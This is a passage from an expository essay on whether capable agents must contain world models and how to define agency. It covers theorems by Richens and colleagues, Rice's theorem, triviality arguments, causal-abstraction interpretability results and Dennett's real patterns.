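To choose well at both prices, the system must store which row applies. To use as little memory as possible, it must discard the order of two different readings. Its memory therefore has exactly one state for each probability. The general proof works the same way. The memory must distinguish sets of evidence that support different probabilities, because some later task requires different actions for them. Distinguishing sets that support the same probabilities would waste memory.

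This result is about an internal state, because everything the system learned in the first stage has to pass through its memory. But the memory can encode the probabilities in any form, and the system does not have to search, since a small table that gives an action for each memory state and price would be enough. The result also assumes perfect choices, minimal memory and a wide enough range of later tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the first assumption. It proves that an agent with low average regret, or shortfall from the best possible performance, on suitable prediction tasks must have predictive structure in its memory, provided that enough of the tasks have one option that is better by a large margin.

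### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that adaptation requires a causal model. Their agent knows how its environment has changed and must do well without retraining. They assume that it makes a single decision, that this decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect its utility, and that the best decision depends on how likely different conditions are. The agent must do well under a very large set of changes, including changes to any variable and changes that happen only some of the time. This requirement is much harder to meet than the causal test of agency, which an improved thermostat can pass by handling one change.

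They prove that anyone who knows the agent's best decisions under all these changes can reconstruct the causal model of every variable that affects its utility. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities happen to balance in very particular ways.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. The agent decides before looking outside. Experimenters leave the weather alone with probability $q$ and otherwise keep it dry. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the agent should take the umbrella when

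$$3qp - (1 - qp) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } qp > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If the agent starts taking the umbrella once $q$ passes 0.5, then $p$ must be 0.5. The experimenters can find causes by changing another variable and repeating the test. If they clear the clouds and the agent then takes the umbrella only at a higher $q$, or never takes it, clouds cause rain. If they jam the barometer and the agent still switches at 0.5, the barometer does not cause rain, no matter how well its readings predict rain.

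Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

They describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could work out either from the other. This does not show that any part of the agent contains the model. A table listing a decision for every value of $q$ would pass the same test, although none of its rows would contain the chance of rain. An observer could find that number only by looking for the row where the decision changes.

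### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argue against this for an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

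Their theorem says that an observer can then estimate the probability $P$ that any given action leads from one state to another. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again involves finding a switch. For example, the mouse on the icy floor moves the way it chose with probability 0.75. Its goal is to try to step right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt, and to end up on the right either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. It must commit to one of these options with its first move.

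| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | at most 8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | at most 9 |

A mouse that always chooses the better option switches at 8, which suggests that each step succeeds roughly 80% of the time. With 100 attempts, it switches at 75, which gives the correct figure of 75%. If the mouse sometimes chooses the worse option, the switch is less exact. For $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 steps, the formula limits the error in this estimate to 0.065. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the limit is 0.005, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard while being badly wrong about rare events.

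Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need such a model if its goals are always one step ahead. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, and that reveals almost nothing about how likely the action is to succeed. They then tested their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

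Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that a capable network's activations must encode the model too, since the activations determine the policy. That is correct, but a probe may not be able to read a value such as 0.75 from the activations at any one moment. An observer may have to run the network on many goals and compare its answers instead.

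*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. Wentworth requires any solution to the agent structure problem to handle hidden states, so this brings the theorem closer to what he wants. If the agent can choose at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

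Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the mouse could choose between stepping right successfully several times in a row and failing once. Four successes (0.32) are more likely than one failure (0.25), but five (0.24) are less likely. An observer who sees the mouse switch its choice between four and five can infer that the probability of a successful step is between 0.72 and 0.76.

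The version for hidden states shows how little planning such an agent may do. Under the best policy in the proof, the mouse wanders at random after its first move, because there is no time limit and it will eventually return to the middle. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic for choosing between the two options. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

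Few real agents are competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent falls short of the required standard, a false model of the environment can also fit its policy. It argues that general agents are near-optimal only at certain critical transitions, such as bottlenecks, and it guarantees an accurate model only at those transitions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies agents that are optimal for a single reward. Such agents may have only a partial world model.

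### Can modelling and planning be merged?

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent keeps its world model apart from its planning. Alex Flint, who also works on the theory of agents, argues that it doesn't have to. Suppose a mouse must choose where to wait on a line, and its penalty is the square of its distance from the cheese. The evidence puts the cheese at 2 with probability 0.75 and at 6 with probability 0.25. A program with separate parts would calculate these probabilities, store them, and then work out the best place to wait, which is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$. Flint's program would start with any plan, such as waiting at 0, and repeat three steps:

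1. Draw some possible world models, which here are positions of the cheese.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Move the plan slightly in the direction that suits each model, and further for models with higher scores.

If the moves gradually get smaller, the plan settles at 3. The program never stores either a best guess about the cheese or a full set of probabilities. Flint says someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to separate the modelling from the planning.

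One reader asked how a program can use models without creating them. Flint's program creates them but discards each one after use. It still predicts how well its plan would do in each possible world, so it evaluates consequences, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires, but it has no lasting model in a separate place. Flint's argument therefore counts against Wentworth's description of the structure more than against the idea that agents must predict.

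Wentworth would also accept a proof in any framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof must rule out all such frameworks. Flint accepts that his program will generally need more computation than one with separate parts, and would like to see a proof that the most efficient version must have separate parts. Given such a proof, a limit on computation might rule out merged programs, much as a limit on length rules out large tables.

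An example from the same discussion suggests how efficiency could separate the parts. A computer that improves a team of robots by copying each day's best performers has no obvious world model, but it gains one if its designers speed it up by training a predictor of how each new robot will perform. The Sokoban network is counterevidence, because the kernels that serve as its transition model also draw its plans. It learned to plan under a tight size limit without separating the two.

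### Rice's theorem and the choice it forces

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits how well anyone can apply a definition of agency by reading a program's code. If a property depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is an agent under a behavioural definition. Any program can be put inside a second one that runs it and then, if it finishes, steers a mouse to cheese. If the first program never finishes, the second never does anything, so it is not an agent under that definition. A procedure that could always detect agents would therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

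Anyone defining agency therefore has to choose between a definition based only on inputs and outputs and one based on structure. The first treats the lookup table and the search program for the stone game alike, but no method can apply it correctly to all code. The second can be checkable, for example if it requires the code to contain a routine of a particular form, but it may then classify programs differently even though they always act identically. It also has to be worded carefully, because checking whether a program ever uses its search routine raises Turing's problem again. Filan hopes to detect agency in source code without running it, which requires a structural definition.

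Garrabrant wants to avoid the choice by finding a class of agent-like architectures that can be defined equally well by behaviour or by form. He admits this seems to conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem, but thinks it might work if the claim were probabilistic and took account of a program's whole history. Wentworth is less concerned, because real agents are not arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is or isn't an agent.

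The theorem does not apply to a single run of a neural network with frozen weights, a fixed number of layers and an input of limited size. Such a network always finishes, and its numbers have limited precision, so it computes a finite function. In principle, we could answer every question about its behaviour by trying every input, though even a hundred yes-or-no inputs allow too many combinations to test. Knowing the network's structure can replace much of that testing. For example, multiplying the layers of a linear network shows what it computes. But two networks that compute the same finite function can still be built differently, so we still have to choose whether to define agency by behaviour or by structure.

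A language model that works as an agent can build on its earlier runs, because it reads its own earlier text and may keep notes. The whole system still has a finite number of states if the text and notes have a maximum length. But if the notes can grow without limit, the system can in principle carry out any program, and Rice's theorem applies to it again, though not to the network inside it.

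## How much depends on the way the system is described?

A structural definition names parts, such as a search process or a stored goal, so anyone who applies it has to decide which states of the system count as those parts. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if people may match physical states to computational states however they like, almost every physical system carries out almost every computation. Philosophers call this a triviality argument. If the argument succeeds, the claim that a network runs a planning algorithm may be true but uninformative, because it is also true of a rock.

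### Relabelling a clock

An observer can describe a clock as playing the stone game. Suppose two stones are left and the search program goes through three states before it moves. A clock also goes through three states in three ticks, so the observer can label each clock state with the corresponding program state.

| Clock reads | Label taken from the search program |
|---|---|
| 1 | taking one stone lets the opponent take the last |
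| 2 | taking two stones wins |
| 3 | choose two |

If carrying out a computation only means passing through matching states in the right order, the clock has searched for a move. The same matching works for any run of any program, as long as the clock doesn't repeat a position before the run ends. Putnam's argument applies to rocks too, because a rock's exact physical state is always changing.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for states and inputs that did not occur. If only one stone had been left, the search program would have taken one. The clock would still have gone from 1 to 3, and its label would still have been "take two stones", even with only one in the pile.

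Chalmers noticed that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose the clock has a dial, which someone sets to the size of the pile before the clock starts. Each combination of dial setting and clock position is a separate state, so an observer can label "dial at 1, clock at 3" as "choose one", "dial at 2, clock at 3" as "choose two", and so on for every other pile. The labels are then correct for every pile, but the observer did all the searching in order to write them.

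He therefore also required the parts to match. The search program keeps the best move found so far in one place and the move it is examining in another. Changing the stored best move halfway through the search can change the program's final choice. The clock has no separate part for the best move so far, so nobody can make the corresponding change.

### Testing a match by swapping states

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea of matching parts precise. A high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of the network always have matching effects.

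The main example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. Someone sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two answers.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network that does this for inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$. Its first two internal units are

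$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

These units are equal only when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first answer. Two more units do the same for the second pair. To test this correspondence, we first run the network on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so it answers yes. We then run it on 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and copy these two values into the first run. This is called an interchange intervention. Changing the algorithm's first answer from "match" to "differ" changes its final answer to no, so the network's answer must also change to no if the correspondence holds.

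Trained networks rarely use a separate unit for each variable, so researchers usually choose a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to turn the activations into a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables between two runs, apply $\phi$ in reverse, and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In earlier work, Geiger and others found the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network using a map that only rotated the activations.

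Even for a tiny circuit, a change of variables can blur the difference between two algorithms. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which one part checks whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part checks the second pair separately. But an observer can define a new variable that is true when the two parts give the same result, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. In the new variables, the circuit carries out the step-by-step algorithm. The intervention becomes awkward, however, because an experimenter has to fix one part and rewire the other to make the first pair "differ" without changing the second pair's answer. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, but they do not think every true claim of this kind explains much.

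### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. They make four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
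- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The map succeeds much as the labels on the clock with a dial do. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can in effect identify the network's inputs, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supply activations that lead to that answer. Geiger and colleagues consider this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it satisfies the causal conditions meant to prevent triviality.

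The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They began with a small network that had learned the pair-matching task. With linear maps, the algorithm was much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network does this part of its computation. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched the network almost perfectly in all three layers. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

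The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on stories in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is the giver and names the other. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm, and did so with 100% accuracy when the models' weights were random.

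A model cannot be running an algorithm for a task it can't do, so in these cases the map must be supplying the computation. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

Some attempts failed. One algorithm for the pair-matching task, which copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm. The maps for the language models also failed when the test stories used names that were not in the training stories.

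Geiger and colleagues point out that theorems about world models are similar in form to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Richens and Everitt, for example, prove that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's decisions. Neither theorem limits how complicated the mapping from the system to the model may be, so neither shows that the system uses the structure in question. People usually treat Richens and Everitt's theorem as an encouraging result about what capable agents contain, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a discouraging one about interpretability.

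### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps is not enough to solve this problem. Sutter and colleagues advise this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly, but admit that they cannot justify it in general. A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions in a network, one that reflects a fact about the input and one that changes the output.

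For a simplified example, suppose $g$ is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman. The network makes the next verb singular if another quantity, $n$, is negative, and plural if it is positive. Every subject is singular, so $n = -1$ throughout, and the network does not use $g$ to choose the verb. Now describe the same activations with two new variables:

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - 1.5g$$

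For a sentence about a man, $u = -1$ and $v = 0.5$. If we replace $u$ with $1$, the value from a sentence about a woman, and convert back, we get $n = v + 1.5u = 2$, so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender then appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, though the network contains no such connection. The researchers trained a map that produced this effect in a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

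That result would mislead nobody, since English has no such rule. Their other main example is more worrying, because it concerns a variable that a network might well use. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If researchers copy the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that often had this effect in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

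The model therefore hardly seems to need the supposed carry variable. The deletion test is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The activations provide further evidence, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for a feature that the model does use, the agreement between a singular subject and a singular verb.

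### One small network, thousands of explanations

Sometimes several explanations pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this in steps is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. When both inputs are true, the first method's intermediate answers are "yes" and "no", and the second method's are "no" and "no".

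The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logical steps, and found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

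Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

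These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. To judge whether a network plans, we need to know whether the explanations disagree about planning more than how many there are. A thousand explanations that all include a search would support the claim that the network searches, but if half of them describe a lookup table, the test leaves that claim unresolved.

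Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. But if "planning" describes a particular mechanism, it matters which explanation is true.

### Which mappings should count?

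The table lists restrictions that these studies propose or that their results suggest.

| Requirement | What it excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match variables to neurons directly | any rewriting of the activations | trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons |
| Use only linear maps | maps that look up each input | parasite features pass, and non-linear features are missed |
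| The map works on new inputs | maps that memorise examples | the new inputs may be too similar to the old ones |
| The map fails on an untrained network | maps that do the whole computation | the map may still do part of it |
| Removing the variable harms performance | variables the network does not use | the network may compensate |

Geiger and colleagues give most weight to whether an algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, the step-by-step algorithm predicts that the child can also handle pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An algorithm found in a network should support similar predictions. They cite work in which researchers located a model's variables using only linear maps, then used those variables to predict which altered versions of a task the model would get right. A map that relies on states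 outside the network's normal operation is unlikely to support such predictions.

A simpler description sometimes explains a system better than one that fits more closely. Suppose a network plays the stone game by searching but makes the wrong move from a pile of five. The description "it searches, except from five" fits perfectly, but it doesn't count the move from five as a mistake. "It searches" fits slightly less well but lets us call that move an error. Geiger and colleagues argue that we can say a system misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. That preference requires someone to decide how much accuracy to give up.

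The claim "this network runs a planning algorithm" is incomplete without the mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, and researchers should decide which mappings to allow before they look for a match. By this standard, the evidence that the Sokoban network plans is fairly good, because Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of its plan from individual channels without training a mapping. A non-linear probe that finds a plan in a language model is weaker evidence, because the probe may have computed the plan itself.

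Researchers may also be able to compare two networks without stating what algorithm either one runs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two networks as sharing an interpretation if every network that could implement one's interpretation could also implement the other's. They estimate this by making many variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task, and comparing the activations.

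Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale where 1 means the method cannot tell two sets of networks apart, sets with the same algorithm scored high, sets with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting set compared with a counting set averaged 0.01. All 600 networks gave the right answer at least 96% of the time, so the method was detecting how they worked rather than how accurate they were. Researchers could use it to compare a suspected planner with networks built to search and networks built to look up their moves. The result would still depend on a chosen level of detail, because Sun and Toneva found that "same algorithm" has no sensible definition without one.

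### Four choices behind a judgment of agency

Restricting the mappings would not satisfy Abel and colleagues. They argue that even people who agree on how a system works must choose a reference frame before they can say whether it has agency. A frame consists of four choices, one for each condition for agency that they take from Barandiaran and colleagues.

The choice of boundary determines what belongs to the system. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person is holding a stick, which could be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose an entire neural network and its random-number generator, or just the last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. Quantities such as the program's best policy can depend on where the boundary is.

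This is the weakest of the four arguments, because choosing a boundary is partly choosing what to ask about. A suitcase weighs more when its contents are included, but that does not make weight a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, and say their conclusion doesn't rest on it alone.

Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes an observer includes. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we credit both the ball and its operator, but when a bird flaps its wings, we credit only the bird. To turn such judgments into a test, Abel and colleagues look to the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables. In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, if the model omits whether the mouse gets the cheese, the algorithm identifies being in a particular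 square as the mouse's goal. If the model also omits where the mouse ends up, the algorithm identifies no agent.

Abel and colleagues argue that anyone can describe any system with outputs as having a goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite results on inverse reinforcement learning showing that many rewards fit the same behaviour. To dismiss the rock's goal as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal is useful for prediction.

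The last choice is what counts as adapting. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A fixed policy that gives a different output for each input adapts all the time if any change in output counts, but never adapts if only a change in the policy itself counts. In earlier work, Abel and others proved that an observer can class any policy either way, depending on which changes the observer counts as meaningful. The frozen language model that changes its choices during a conversation is an example.

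Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical. They leave it to later work to define a reference frame mathematically and to prove that agency depends on one. Their four claims are also more cautious than their conclusion. For example, they claim that some cases have two plausible sets of variables that lead to opposite verdicts. All plausible frames could still give the same verdict on other systems, perhaps including bacteria and bricks.

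Abel and colleagues' use of the word "arbitrary" is harder to defend. They show that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. People once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a form of motion, but this did not make heat depend on anyone's perspective, because one description turned out to be better. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive power might be one. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them is not arbitrary.

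Rajcic and Søgaard similarly say that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model researchers used to study it, and that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find some. They read Dennett as allowing several equally valid descriptions of a system's intentions if each predicts well in its own context, and conclude that anyone who adopts his approach gives up on objective measurement.

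Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing how they behave, without first attributing goals to them. Researchers could observe, for example, whether a system persists or responds to norms. This is useful for safety whatever the right definition of a goal is. But the results still depend on how the system is described, because a researcher who reports that a system persisted must say what it persisted in doing. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be practical tools if researchers state the measures' assumptions openly.

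### Relative but exact

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and so agency could not be objective. Abel and colleagues could simply accept this consequence. It would count against their view only if there were independent reasons to think that agency is objective. Kagan and colleagues' own classes also depend on an observer's choices.

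The objection also assumes that a feature of a system can't be objective if it depends on a frame. Velocity is a counterexample. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and it would be false to say that the passenger's speed is 12 relative to the train.

Many measures of agency and autonomy depend on how the system is described. For example, the thermostat with a middle band has exactly a third of a bit of autonomy relative to its current reading and a ninth of a bit relative to its last two readings. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of an agent, which requires an observer to specify what counts as outside the system and over what period. The paper compares two systems only when those choices are the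 same for both.

Unlike velocity, a measure of agency cannot be converted from one frame to another by a general rule. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's velocity in one frame into the velocity in the other. But knowing that the thermostat scores a third of a bit does not tell an observer what it would score with a different boundary. The observer would have to recalculate the score from the mechanism. Observers with different frames can therefore share a complete mechanistic description and use it to check each other's results.

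### Patterns that help with prediction

Dennett did not think his approach made beliefs and goals a matter of taste. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has discovered that description.

He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, known as gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who notices a glider can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way. Someone who knows only the rule for single cells has to calculate the state of each cell in the area 400 times. The rule does not include gliders, but anyone betting on which cells will be on can avoid a great deal of calculation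 by using the pattern, whether or not they are interested in gliders.

This is a reason to reject the relabelled clock. Describing the clock as searching for a move does not help anyone predict what it will do, because the labels add nothing to the fact that 3 follows 2. Someone also has to run the search program elsewhere to write the labels. Knowing that a real program searches for winning moves lets an observer predict what it will do with a pile of seven stones. The maps that aligned an algorithm with untrained language models look more like the clock's labels. They add a large trained function to the description, and those for the story task did not work on new names.

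Dennett's standard also limits what an observer can choose in a reference frame. Saying that a rock stays where it is predicts its behavior as well as saying that its goal is to convince people that it is a rock, and is simpler. But saying that the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese lets an observer predict how it will move in mazes that nobody has tried yet.

But prediction doesn't settle every dispute. Dennett accepted that two patterns can fit the same data about equally well, and that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse is an example. We can predict the same moves by assuming that it loves cheese or that it hates cheese, and the two accounts are about equally short.
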